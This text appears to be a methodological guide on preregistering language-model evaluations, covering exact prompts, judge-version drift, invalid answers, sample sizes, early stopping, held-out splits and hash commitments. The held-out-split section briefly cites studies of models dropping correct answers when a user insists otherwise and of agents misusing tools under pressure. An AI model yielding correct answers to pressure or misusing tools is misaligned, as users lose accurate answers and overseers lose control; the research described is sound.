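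The judge's version matters because a new version may mark differently. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) measured how scores changed when one version of a judge replaced another, and found shifts of −0.31 for a Qwen judge, +0.30 for a Gemma judge and −0.65 for a Mistral judge. The Gemma estimate is only just distinguishable from zero, but the shifts went in both directions, so an evaluator couldn't correct for new versions with one standard adjustment. Checking the judge against people may not reveal the change. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered audit of models that mark essays, tests for "silent drift", in which a new version becomes harsher or more lenient while its agreement with human markers stays almost the same.

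A score can be missing because the model refused, because the parser couldn't read the answer, or because the connection failed. Resending a request is usually harmless after a failed connection, but doing so after a refusal can greatly lower the final refusal rate. If a model refuses 20% of the time, independently on each attempt, allowing up to three attempts cuts that rate to 0.2³, or 0.8%.

Thomas and colleagues registered a rule for invalid answers. They would rerun each one once at the same settings, drop it if it failed again, and discard all of a model's results if more than half its answers were invalid. Under this rule, GPT-5.5 chose the second day in 53.70% of its valid answers to the plain food-diary prompt, just over their 53% threshold for an effect. With 100 pairs, that percentage can only be 29 out of 54, so 46 answers had been dropped. If the plan had kept all 100 pairs in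 the denominator, the rate would have been 29%. In *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026), only two of 9,600 judgements were missing. The researchers left them out of the paired comparisons, but scoring them zero would have given nearly the same result. Evaluators don't know in advance how many answers will be unusable, so they need a rule in either case.

### Three templates

Vaccaro offers a template for experiments with AI agents. Thomas and colleagues adapted the eight short questions on the registration site AsPredicted. Carro and colleagues' PREP-Eval protocol covers a whole evaluation in six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. Evaluators register at step 3.2, the end of the project plan phase, and file a final report at step 6.4.

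| | Vaccaro | Thomas and colleagues | Carro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Complete text, including system message and examples | Prompt text, listed with the settings for each condition | No request for the text before registration |
| Model | Exact version and access date, or a hash of the weights | A rule for choosing a model not yet released | Name, version and other details where available |
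| Invalid answers | Rules for malformed, refused and filtered answers | Definition of a valid answer, rerun rule, and a limit beyond which the model is dropped | No specific request |
| Judge model | Prompt, version, and handling of disagreement or refusal | No separate question | The role of any AI judge |
| Pilot | How many prompts and which models the researcher tried | No separate question | Pilot takes place after registration |
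| Purpose | Hypotheses, marked confirmatory or exploratory | Hypothesis and direction of effect | Stakeholders, intended use, success criteria, reasons for choosing the method |
| After the run | Plans for sharing outputs and code | Follow-up models | Final report explaining deviations |

Vaccaro's question about pilots is the most useful item that the other two lack, because researchers may have tried fifteen prompts and registered the best one. She also asks researchers to attest that they have not begun collecting data, and although they could lie, they would have to make a specific false statement to do so.

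Thomas and colleagues ask for a rule precise enough that an outsider could decide whether any newly released model qualifies. The rule has to name the eligible model families and set thresholds, such as a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score. Most evaluators want to test a model that already exists, so they won't need such a rule. But Thomas and colleagues' limit on invalid answers belongs in any plan.

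Only Carro and colleagues make evaluators explain why they chose a particular test, and they don't accept popularity as a sufficient reason. But an evaluator could complete every task up to registration without writing down a single prompt. Evaluators run the pilot at step 4.1, after registration, then adjust the protocol and document the changes. At step 5.1 they look through the data and adjust the analysis plan before running the planned analysis. The final report should disclose all this, but the original registration no longer shows that the evaluator chose the prompt and the analysis before seeing results.

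An evaluator can keep PREP-Eval's early phases and add a second registration, containing the final prompts and scoring program, between the pilot and the full run. Carro and colleagues allow for repeated versions, so this fits their protocol. The evaluator would still have to add tool descriptions and chat formatting, which are missing from Vaccaro's description of her template's fields and from the other two templates.

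### A specification locked before the run

Zhang's July 2026 study comes close to fully committing to its exact prompts. To test whether models can work out unfamiliar physics, Zhang described three imaginary or historical worlds in everyday language. In one, force produces speed instead of acceleration. The model reads 12 observations, such as a block stopping the instant a hand stops pulling it. It must infer the rules, restate them in usable form, predict new cases and review its own work. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made five attempts per world.

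Before collecting data, Zhang locked one file per world containing the predictions, the pass criteria, the verbatim prompts and the judging scripts. One criterion for the force-and-speed world is that a stone dropped from a tower twice as tall must take about twice as long to land, compared with about 1.4 times as long under ordinary physics. The prompt explicitly bans words such as "acceleration" and "friction", even in denials such as "there is no acceleration". Without the rule on denials, a judge could have excused that phrase in one answer and failed it in another.

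Zhang also recorded predictions, including one that was wrong. In the hardest world, where everything measurable shrinks by 1% a second, Zhang expected models to fail mostly by inventing a hidden quantity, such as energy, to explain the decline. Only one of the eight failures at the first stage took that form.

Locking the judging scripts did not make the judges reliable. A Claude model and a GPT model marked every answer, and a human audit would settle their disagreements if they disagreed in more than 25% of cases. Disagreement exceeded that threshold in all three worlds. The audit upheld the Claude judge's verdict in 10 of 12 disputed cases in the force-and-speed world, and the GPT judge's in 14 of 17 in a world based on Aristotle's physics. An evaluator who had registered either judge alone would have followed the plan and still got many of these verdicts wrong. The audit also reviewed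 only disagreements, so it would have missed any mistake that both judges made.

In the shrinking world, the GPT judge reported forbidden words that did not appear in the answer, or flagged words that were not on the list. The audit found such errors in 16 of its 18 disputed verdicts. A short program that searched for the listed words would have prevented most of them, although a few words on the list, such as "potential" in its physics sense, need judgement.

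Zhang also changed a prompt after seeing results. In the initial round on the first two worlds, models often produced long, repetitive lists of rules, so Zhang added a paragraph asking for the smallest sufficient set. More attempts then passed in both worlds. Zhang locked the new version separately, kept the old one, and says which results came from which round. But the headline figure of 6 passes in 15 for each of these worlds comes from the revised prompt, tested on the same observations as the first, so it is the score of a prompt developed on the test itself. Zhang's list of what the locked files contain also leaves out the exact model versions, which are in the run records.

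### One evaluation, registered twice

Suppose the dose evaluator plans to test an invented model called Medley 3. A vague registration might read:

> We will test whether Medley 3 can calculate medicine doses. We will ask 50 multiple-choice questions four times each, using a standard pharmacist prompt, and report accuracy. We will exclude invalid responses.

An exact one takes about a page, plus the files:

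- **Model:** medley-3-2026-11-20, through the provider's API, 11–15 January 2027. We stop if the provider returns any other name.
- **Settings:** temperature 0.7, top-p 1, at most 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per answer, no tools, and a new conversation for every request.
- **System message:** "You assist a hospital pharmacist."
- **User message:** two solved examples, the question, then "End with a single letter." The file prompts.json contains all 50 complete prompts.
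- **Scoring:** score.py reads the last line, removes spaces, asterisks and full stops, and accepts only A, B, C or D.
- **Refusals and unreadable answers:** we count them as wrong and do not retry them.
- **Failed connections:** we resend the same request up to three times. We report any answers still missing, and give no score if there are more than ten.
- **Main result:** the share of all answers received that are correct. Any other summary is exploratory.
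- **Pilot:** we tried six prompts on 20 other questions with this model and kept the one that produced the fewest unreadable answers.

The table shows which later changes a reader could detect by comparing each plan with full records of the run.

| Later change | Vague plan | Exact plan |
|---|---|---|
| Testing another company's model | Exposed | Exposed |
| Asking 40 questions instead of 50 | Exposed | Exposed |
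| Moving to a newer version of Medley 3 | Hidden | Exposed |
| Replacing the solved examples | Hidden | Exposed |
| Leaving out refusals | Hidden, since "invalid" could include them | Exposed |
| Counting a question as right if any of four answers is right | Hidden, since "accuracy" could mean this | Exposed |
| Running everything twice and reporting the better run | Hidden | Hidden |
| A change to the model behind the same name | Hidden | Hidden |

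The change in how refusals are counted could by itself move the score by several points. If 148 of 200 answers are right and 12 are refusals, the score is 74% with refusals counted as wrong and 79% with them excluded. Both figures are consistent with the vague plan.

### One prompt or several

Critics can still object that any single registered prompt is arbitrary, however exactly the plan records it. Vaccaro agrees that no single study can show a result holds for every reasonable prompt, but she argues that registration at least shows which prompt the researcher set out to test.

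An arbitrary prompt is still much better than a selected one, although the objection is right about how far the result generalises. Suppose the scores from different reasonable wordings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of five points. An evaluator who picks one wording at random will typically miss the average by about five points, and is as likely to land above it as below. The best of twelve will on average be about eight points too high. A prompt chosen for scoring best in a pilot may also score above the average wording, which is another reason to report how many prompts the evaluator tried.

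Sometimes one prompt is the right choice. If a hospital will use Medley 3 with a fixed system message, the evaluator should test that message. To support a claim about how well the model calculates doses in general, the evaluator needs to register a set of wordings and a rule for combining their scores, as Vaccaro proposes. If five wordings scored 76%, 74%, 73%, 71% and 58%, for example, the rule would determine how to combine those scores into one result.

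The mean, 70.4%, suits a claim about typical performance. If the wordings are a random sample of those that people might use, the error from the choice of wording shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of their number, from about five points with one wording to 2.2 with five. Using more wordings need not require more queries. The evaluator can ask every question once in each of four wordings instead of four times in one, though this makes it harder to separate the effect of wording from random variation between answers.

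The worst-case score, 58%, suits someone who needs the model to work however staff phrase the request. This score tends to fall as the evaluator adds wordings, even if the model is no less reliable. Under the same assumptions, the lowest of five scores is on average about six points below the mean, and the lowest of 20 is about nine points below. A worst-case score therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports the number of wordings.

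A specification curve shows every result in order from lowest to highest, usually with marks underneath showing the choices that produced each one. Vaccaro used one to display the results of her 2,430 versions of the anchoring experiment. It leaves out the least information, but it doesn't give a single conclusion. An evaluator who needs one must also register a rule for interpreting the curve, such as "we will claim success if at least 90% of the results exceed 70%".

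Thomas and colleagues are sceptical of robustness checks in general, because researchers can choose which ones to run and report. Registering the checks prevents selective reporting, but the choice of checks can still be biased. For example, five nearly identical prompt wordings will give nearly identical scores, which are little help in predicting the score for a different wording. Evaluators can reduce this problem by asking several pharmacists to write the request independently and registering every version they submit.

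### When later prompts depend on earlier answers

Some evaluators can't write every prompt in advance. They may need early results to set the difficulty, or they may be testing a conversation in which each message responds to the last one. In both cases they can register the rule that produces the next prompt.

In Vaccaro's example of adjusting difficulty, the researcher adds 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20% and takes harder items from a backup set if it is above 90%. The thresholds are clear, but the plan would also have to include the added context and the backup items, or the researcher could still write them after seeing the pilot.

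*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* instead uses a separate lock for each stage. Before collecting any of a stage's judge outputs, the researchers fixed its prompts, settings and analysis code, and they logged every later amendment. This let them use what they learned in one stage to design the next. Each lock covers only the data collected after it, so a pattern they noticed in the second stage could become a confirmatory test in the third but not in the second.

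For a conversation, let hₜ be everything that the evaluator and the model have written up to turn t, and let mₜ₊₁ be the evaluator's next message. The evaluator can't register mₜ₊₁ itself, but can register the function f that produces it:

mₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ)

Each of Zhang's four stages uses a fixed prompt template with a gap for earlier answers. The software inserts only the model's final text, leaving out its reasoning, and opens a new session. Anyone with the templates and the answers can rebuild every prompt exactly.

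The dose evaluation might need branches. Suppose the first message leaves out the patient's weight to test whether the model asks for it. The evaluator could register three replies: "18 kg" if the model asks for the weight, "Please give your best estimate" if it refuses to answer, and "Are you sure?" if it states a dose. The plan must also specify how the software sorts the model's answers into these groups, what it does with an answer that fits none of them, and how many turns it allows.

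If a second model plays the pharmacist, f is no longer fully predictable. The evaluator can register that model's version, settings and instructions, but a reader can't recompute its messages, only check that they came from the registered set-up. With a human tester, the reader can't check even that. The evaluator can register the tester's instructions and time limit, but much of f depends on the tester's judgment and stays unwritten.

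Agents, which are models that take a series of actions with tools, get much of their later input from their environment. An agent that opens a patient's file reads the contents, and an agent that makes a mistake may read an error message. The plan therefore has to include the starting files, the tools and their code, the limits on steps and spending, and the condition that ends the run. A live website can change between the plan and the run, or between two attempts. The evaluator can register a saved copy or state in the plan that this part of the prompt isn't fixed.

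## Fixing how many questions and answers to collect, and when to stop

An evaluator who has fixed the prompt, model and scorer can still shift the score by changing how much data they collect. In the dose evaluation, the model scored 74% on 50 questions with four answers to each. Suppose its running average had been 80% after the first 30 questions. With no registered sample size, the evaluator could have stopped there and published 80%, and every prompt would still have matched the registration.

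The sampling plan rules this out. It should also specify which questions the claim is about, how the evaluator draws them, what to exclude, and which single estimate, with its margin of error, counts as the result.

### Which questions the claim is about

The 74% could describe accuracy on those 50 questions or on dose calculations in general. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the similar questions that someone might have asked.

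The best estimates of a model's accuracy on the 50 questions (benchmark accuracy) and on dose calculations in general (generalized accuracy) are usually about the same, but their margins of error differ. The uncertainty in benchmark accuracy comes from randomness in the model's answers. Generalized accuracy is also uncertain because the evaluator could have used a different 50 questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work.

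Most evaluators want to draw conclusions about more than the questions they tested, but they rarely have a random sample to support this. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) assumes that an evaluation's questions were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population". In practice somebody wrote them, so the usual margin of error describes, at best, other questions that the same person might have written in the same way.

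The dose evaluator could do better by listing a year of a hospital's weight-based prescriptions and drawing questions from the list at random. The plan would include the list, the program that draws the questions and the random seed. An evaluator who had already tried the model on the whole list could search for a seed that gives an easy sample, so it is safer to take the seed from something nobody controls, such as a lottery draw held after registration. The evaluator can still commit to exact prompts by registering one for every prescription on the list.

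### How many questions, and how many answers to each

Give each question a number between 0 and 1, the model's chance of answering it correctly. The between-item variance, B, measures how much that chance differs from one question to another. The within-item variance, W, measures how much single answers to the same question vary, averaged over the questions. With n questions and K repeats of each, Miller shows that the standard error of the mean score, which is roughly its typical distance from the true value, is

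SE = √(B/n + W/(nK))

With 200 questions, B = 0.09 and W = 0.15, values that fit a model scoring around 60%, collecting one answer per question gives a standard error of √(0.09/200 + 0.15/200), or 3.5 percentage points. If the claim concerns only these 200 questions, their difficulty adds no sampling error, so the B term drops out and the standard error is √(0.15/200), or 2.7 points.

| Repeats of each question | Total answers | Standard error, wider set of questions | Standard error, these 200 questions only |
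|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 3.5 points | 2.7 points |
| 2 | 400 | 2.9 points | 1.9 points |
| 4 | 800 | 2.5 points | 1.4 points |
| 10 | 2,000 | 2.3 points | 0.9 points |
| No limit | No limit | 2.1 points | 0 |

The error for the wider claim never falls below 2.1 points, however many repeats the evaluator collects, because asking the same 200 questions again gives no information about how the model would handle a new one. Spending 2,000 answers on 2,000 different questions would bring the error down to 1.1 points, less than half the error from ten repeats of 200 questions. New questions are therefore the better choice when they are easy to obtain. Repeats make sense when questions are scarce, when the claim concerns a fixed set, or when the evaluator wants to know how consistent the model is.

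The right balance depends on B and W, which vary widely between tests. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of skills for teaching second languages with 1,000 tasks and three repeats, differences between tasks made up 85–92% of the total variance, so further repeats would have added little. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), GPT-5.1 answered 200 questions four times with the help of a scientific simulator, and got 118 of them right on some runs and wrong on others. Even tests with the same average can need different plans. NIST gives the example of two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%, one about simple tables of penguins and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent on each penguin question, but their results differed more from one penguin question to the next. An evaluator would therefore gain more from extra questions on the penguin task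 and from extra repeats on the logic task.

A pilot with at least two repeats per question gives rough values for both variances. The 200 answers in the dose evaluation give B ≈ 0.108 and W ≈ 0.087, so the standard error for dose questions in general is 5.1 points. The 95% interval, about two standard errors either side, runs from 64% to 84%. For the 50 questions alone, the standard error is 2.1 points and the interval runs from 70% to 78%. Treating the 200 answers as 200 separate questions would give a standard error of 3.1 points, which is wrong for both claims. Miller warns against this because several answers to one question are not independent. The safe method for the wider claim is to average each question's repeats first, then calculate the standard error from the spread of those averages.

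Halving the interval's margin from ten points either side to five takes four times as many questions, so the plan would need about 200, with four repeats each.

Comparisons need their own calculation. An evaluator who compares two models should ask both the same questions and analyse the difference on each one, since a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a true difference δ 80% of the time with a 5% false positive rate. Leaving aside the randomness of single answers, it is

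n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ω² / δ²

where ω² is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' chances. With ω² = 1/9, which Miller considers reasonable, detecting a three-point difference takes about 969 questions. By the same formula, a test with 50 questions can reliably detect only a difference of about 13 points, and that is before adding any randomness in the answers. A plan to find out whether one model calculates doses three points better than another with 50 questions will probably fail, and the evaluator can learn this before paying for a run.

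### Questions that share a source, and very small samples

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Suppose the evaluator wrote the 50 dose questions about ten patients, five for each. If the model misreads one patient's record, it may get all five wrong. The 50 questions therefore provide as much information as between ten and 50 independent questions, depending on how strongly the scores for the same patient are correlated. If that correlation is 0.5, they provide as much as about 17.

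Miller calculated standard errors with and without this adjustment, using results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On a set of mathematics questions translated into several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it hardly changed. An evaluator can't assume the adjustment will be small, so the plan should record which questions share a source and commit to using the adjusted standard error.

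Software that generates variants of a question can produce very large tests that give much less information than their size suggests. *ASyMOB* (2025), an algebra benchmark, has an average of 354 variants of each original question. After allowing for question difficulty and the strength of the models, its margin of error is about what 1,440 independent questions would give, which is roughly the number of variants of four originals.

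Small samples can also make the standard error misleading. In the hardest of Zhang's physics worlds, the models failed all 15 attempts, so the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the models could never pass. An exact binomial interval, which includes every success rate that could plausibly have produced the result, runs from 0% to 22%. In each of the other two worlds, the models passed 6 of 15 attempts, and the interval runs from 16% to 68%.

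Even these wide intervals understate the uncertainty. They treat 15 attempts by three different models as interchangeable, and they apply only to further attempts at the same world. For a claim about unfamiliar physics in general, the number of worlds matters most, and the study used three.

Pilditch (2026) recommends Bayesian methods for sparse data in *Knowing When to Stop*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute. These methods combine the results with a prior, a starting assumption about which success rates are likely, and give a "credible interval" that doesn't require a large sample. This is a good option, but the prior has the most influence when there are few data. The plan should therefore specify the prior, because an evaluator who chooses it after seeing the answers has another way to adjust the result.

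### Settings, seeds and exclusions

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise instead of collecting repeats, unless the claim is about the model at that temperature. For example, if a model's chances of answering true/false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at temperature 1, the variance between questions (B) is 1/12 and the average variance within a question (W) is 1/6, which add up to 1/4. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, so each chance becomes 0 or 1. W falls to zero, but B rises to 1/4, so a single answer per question is exactly as noisy as before and repeats no longer help. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. If the chances are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 at temperature 1, the average rises from 67% to 75% at temperature zero.

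As Zhang found, evaluators can't always set the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many model providers, says that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports the temperature, top-p and top-k settings, and that it will ignore them. It also says that, for Claude 4.6 and newer models, it ignored its standard field for reasoning effort until 22 June 2026. This field controls how much a model works through a problem before answering, so an evaluator who sent the same request on 21 June and 23 June could have tested the model at two different levels of effort.

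An ignored setting is worse than a rejected one because nothing in the run looks wrong. LiteLLM, a program that connects to many providers, stops with an error by default when a model doesn't accept a setting, but users can tell it to drop the setting and continue (*Drop Unsupported Params*). Unless the customer asks otherwise, OpenRouter may send a request to a provider that doesn't support everything in it. Evaluators should choose the strict option in both cases and register that choice.

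Evaluators can also test whether a setting works by sending one open-ended prompt 20 times each at temperature 0 and temperature 1. If the answers vary equally in both batches, the provider is probably ignoring the requested temperature, and the plan should name the default setting instead. The result will apply to the model as that provider served it on those dates, which may be all the evaluator needs.

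If the evaluator runs the model locally, the plan should give each of the four repeats its own seed. A fixed seed can make an answer reproducible, but using the same seed for all four repeats may produce four copies of one answer.

The plan also needs a rule for dropping questions. The evaluator may find a wrong answer key during the run, and will be more inclined to check the keys of questions the model failed. One fair rule is to have two pharmacists who haven't seen the model's answers check every key, and to drop a question only if both agree that its key is wrong. The evaluator can then report the score with and without the dropped questions.

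### How looking early inflates false positives

The evaluator in the earlier example tests whether the line "You assist a hospital pharmacist" improves the doses, when it actually makes no difference. The evaluator plans to ask 200 questions with and without the line, tests the difference after 40, 80, 120, 160 and 200 questions, and stops as soon as a p-value is below 5%. Each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, but the chance of at least one false positive across the five tests is about 14%.

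The psychologist Daniël Lakens, in the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis*, credits this figure to Armitage and colleagues, who published it in 1969. It is lower than the 23% for five independent tests because each look includes all the data from earlier looks, but it keeps rising with each additional look. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the overall false positive rate for different numbers of equally spaced looks, and the stricter threshold that would bring it back to 5%.

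| Looks at the data | False positives if every look uses 5% | Threshold per look that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

After 1,000 looks at the data, the false positive rate is 53%, and with no limit on looks a false positive becomes certain. Medical trials faced this risk in practice. Pocock asked the organisers of 40 cancer trials about their methods, and 33 had analysed the results while the trial was running. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

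An evaluator who reports only a score can also be tempted to stop when the result looks good. After 20 questions, the standard error in the dose evaluation is about eight points, so the running average will often be well above its final value. An evaluator who is free to stop at any time can wait until the average is high and report that.

### Registering a rule for stopping early

Evaluators have good reasons to stop early. Pilditch notes that a single task can cost hundreds of dollars in some agent evaluations. The answer is also sometimes clear long before the evaluation ends.

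The simplest solution, shown in the right-hand column of the table, is for the evaluator to register five looks and stop only if a test gives a p-value below 1.58%. Pocock illustrates this with a lymphoma trial. At the fifth and last look, tumours had responded in 23 of 67 patients on two drugs and 31 of 59 on three. An ordinary test gives a p-value just below 5%, which a researcher who had looked only once could have called significant. But it is above the 1.58% threshold for five looks, and Pocock calls the advantage of the third drug "interesting but inconclusive".

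This method works only if the evaluator fixes the number of looks in advance. An evaluator who registers two looks at a 2.94% threshold and then adds three more inflates the error rate again. According to the James Lind Library, which documents the history of medical trials, Klim McPherson urged researchers in 1974 to put the number and timing of looks in the protocol.

A stricter threshold makes a real effect harder to detect, so the evaluator has to plan for a larger sample. With two looks and a 90% chance of detecting the expected effect, the maximum sample grows by 10%. But if the effect is as large as expected, the study will need 22% fewer observations on average than one with a single look, because it often stops halfway. *Sequential Analysis*, the source of these figures, also describes more flexible rules. One of them, alpha spending, lets researchers change the timing and number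 of looks as long as the results so far don't influence the decision to look. It also lets them adjust the threshold if they collect slightly more data than they registered. In the chapter's example, a researcher planned 198 observations and got 206, and the threshold for the last test fell from 2.16% to 2.08%.

Some newer methods remain valid however often the evaluator looks at the results. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests how well models read price charts, uses one because evaluators often have to end runs early when the budget runs out or a provider withdraws a model. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each result at odds that would be fair if there were no effect. If there is no effect, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so the evaluator can stop and claim an effect as soon as the stake reaches 20. For estimating a score, the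 equivalent is a confidence sequence. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval keeps its guarantee only at a number of questions fixed in advance, whereas a confidence sequence keeps it throughout the run. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026), which applies the idea to leaderboards, reports that this flexibility reduces precision only slightly at looks the evaluator had planned anyway.

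Evaluators using these methods still need a plan, because the guarantee covers only the stopping time. Without one, they could run three of the methods and report whichever crosses its threshold first, or change how the bets respond to the results.

Evaluators may also stop for reasons other than a significant difference. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, list several, including a narrow enough interval, a score clearly above or below a required level, and little prospect of finding a difference that matters. On a leaderboard of 206 models that work with images and text, they found that stopping once the interval reached 2.5 points either side saved 80% of the cost. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) points out that savings are smaller when two models are similar, since comparing them may take almost the whole benchmark.

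Pilditch wrote software that stops an evaluation when a credible interval is narrow enough. In nine test settings, most with 200 questions and ten repeats, it would have collected between 57% and 97% fewer answers, and the scores at the stopping point differed from the full scores by 0.6 points on average. The evaluator has to shuffle the questions, because a file that begins with easy ones will inflate the score if the run stops early. The evaluation framework that the software works with does not shuffle questions by default.

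The software also has a fallback, which ends the run when further answers have almost stopped narrowing the interval. In the worked example with 200 questions, no number of repeats can shrink the 95% interval for the wider claim below about eight points from end to end, so a run planned to stop at five points would never end without the fallback. But a run that ends on the fallback hasn't reached the planned precision, so the evaluator should register both rules and report which one ended the run.

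For a few hundred cheap questions, all this is more trouble than it is worth. The evaluator can collect every answer before scoring any. A complete sampling plan for the dose evaluation could then be short:

> Our claim is about patients who received a weight-based prescription at this hospital in 2026. We will draw 200 of them at random, using the first lottery result after registration as the seed, and ask one question about each. We will collect four answers per question at the provider's default temperature, and score nothing until the run is complete. Two pharmacists who have not seen the answers will check every answer key, and we will drop a question only if both reject its key. Our main result is the average of the question averages, with a 95% interval calculated from their spread.

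### A held-out split, scored once

Under Hofman and colleagues' protocol, researchers develop a method on one part of their data and use the rest only once, as a test. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) took a similar approach on a large scale in *Strangers to Themselves*.

The researchers tested whether language models can predict their own behaviour. In one of their nine evaluations, a model answers general-knowledge questions in 57 subjects, and a user then insists that a different option is right. The researchers recorded how often the model abandoned a correct answer in each subject, based on 20 questions, and compared that with the rate the model predicted. They used 34 subjects to choose their prompts and settings, and held back the other 23.

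Before scoring any predictions on the held-back data, they wrote down 13 expected outcomes. They set the numerical limits by fixed rules, such as the development result plus 0.10, and drafted the wording they would use if a claim failed. Nine of the 13 expectations held exactly as written, including the main finding that a model predicts its own behaviour no better when asked about itself than when asked about AI agents in general.

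One of the other four predictions held in part. Blandfort and Pawar had predicted how the evaluations would rank by how much of the behaviour was particular to each model. They were right about the bottom two, but PropensityBench, which tests whether agents misuse tools under pressure, came fourth instead of in the top two.

Two results from the development data failed on the held-back data, one in the part that mattered and the other completely. In development, models' predictions had fitted their own behaviour better than other models' behaviour, mainly on PropensityBench, where the correlation was 0.21 higher, and on a knowledge test, where it was 0.17 higher. On the held-back data these differences were −0.11 and +0.03. The small overall advantage stayed within its registered limit, but the pattern across tests had disappeared. The researchers had also tried to predict a model's behaviour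 by observing it in invented scenarios. Showing the real test questions to the program that wrote the scenarios had improved the correlation by 0.22 in development, but made no difference on the held-back data. Without a held-back split, a paper could have reported either result as an interesting finding.

The last one was a claim that the largest models describe themselves no better than smaller ones. The measured advantage was only 0.02, but its interval ran from −0.12 to +0.17, and the plan required the researchers to rule out an advantage of 0.05. The evidence didn't contradict the claim, but there was too little of it to meet that requirement, so they made the weaker statement that they had found no improvement.

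Nine out of 13 is a good record, although how good depends on how demanding the expectations were. One claim required a correlation of no more than 0.17 and passed easily, with a result of 0.03. Another, that observing a model in invented scenarios would predict its behaviour with a correlation below 0.12, passed narrowly, with a result of 0.105 on the eight evaluations that the plan specified. Including a ninth evaluation raised the correlation to 0.14, over the limit. Blandfort and Pawar had excluded the ninth from these tests in advance, and they disclose that they had run an early pilot on it. If they had not fixed the scope beforehand, they could have determined whether this claim passed by choosing whether to include the ninth evaluation.

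They also registered their threshold for excluding unreliable data. Of 108 combinations of model and evaluation, they dropped nine because the model behaved the same way throughout, leaving nothing to predict, and six because the measurements were too noisy. The filter used only the models' measured behaviour, so it couldn't favour one prediction method over another.

The researchers set the plan before they scored the held-back predictions, but not necessarily before they began collecting data. The plan protects against choosing claims to fit the results only if nobody looked at the held-back data early, and readers have to take the researchers' word for that.

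## Using a hash and a timestamp to prove when the plan existed

A registered plan protects readers only if they can tell that it existed before the model's answers. The simplest proof is to publish the plan before the run, but evaluators often have reason to keep their questions secret. A developer who reads them can train a model on them, and some questions about weapons or cyberattacks are unsafe to print. An evaluator can instead publish a timestamped hash of the plan, which shows that the plan existed by that time without revealing its text.

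### The procedure

The usual hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a fingerprint of 256 bits, written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows how to find two different files that share one. For the medicine-dose evaluation, the procedure would be:

1. The evaluator writes one text file containing the plan and the SHA-256 hash of every other file the run needs, such as prompts.json and score.py.
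2. A random number generator produces a salt of 32 bytes, and the evaluator adds it to the text file on a line of its own.
3. The evaluator computes the SHA-256 hash of the text file.
4. The evaluator publishes this hash and has an independent party date it.
5. The evaluator runs the evaluation.
6. The evaluator publishes the text file, with its salt, and the files it lists. Anyone can then recompute every hash and compare.

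*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) tests how models handle conflicting information. Before producing any model output on a test, it recorded the system, every baseline command, the data files, the scorer and the hypotheses in one file, together with SHA-256 hashes.

Cryptographers call the published hash a commitment. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, define a commitment scheme as a procedure that takes a message m and a random value ρ and returns a commitment. With SHA-256, it can be written as

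c = SHA-256(ρ ‖ m)

where ρ is the salt, m is the rest of the file, and ‖ means joining the two. A good scheme has two properties. It is binding if nobody can feasibly open the same commitment as two different messages, which protects the reader from an evaluator who wants to swap plans. It is hiding if the commitment reveals nothing about the message, which protects the evaluator's questions until the reveal.

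Evaluators should publish the whole hash, because shortening it can weaken binding. *Don't Pick a Winner* lists only the first 16 characters of each hash in its appendix. By trying different salts, an evaluator could find two plans whose hashes share those 16 characters in roughly ten billion attempts, which one computer can make in hours. Matching all 64 characters would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

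If the boundary between the salt and the plan isn't fixed before hashing, the evaluator can move it later and reveal a slightly different plan with the same hash. Putting the salt on its own labelled line or giving it a fixed length prevents this.

### Why one changed space breaks the match

SHA-256 hashes every byte in a file, including bytes that readers can't see. If someone adds a space at the end of a line, or a text editor changes the line endings, the new hash will look unrelated to the old one. The project page for falsify, a tool for committing to evaluation criteria, gives an example in which lowering a pass threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 changes a hash that begins 9cb2a71b into one that begins 77559d46. A reader comparing the hashes can tell that the file has changed, but not whether the change was a stray space or a new threshold.

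Even an innocent edit can stop a plan from matching its recorded hash. *LuthorSQL* (2026), a study of a model that writes database queries, hashed its private registrations and added later notes below the registered text. But in one file it filled in a placeholder for the run details inside the registered text, so the recorded hash now matches only the first saved version.

Storing the hash takes care, because adding a hash to a file changes the file's hash. Zhang put each hash in the header of the plan it describes, so a program that checks the hash has to know which text to leave out. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* keeps the hash in a separate file, which is simpler.

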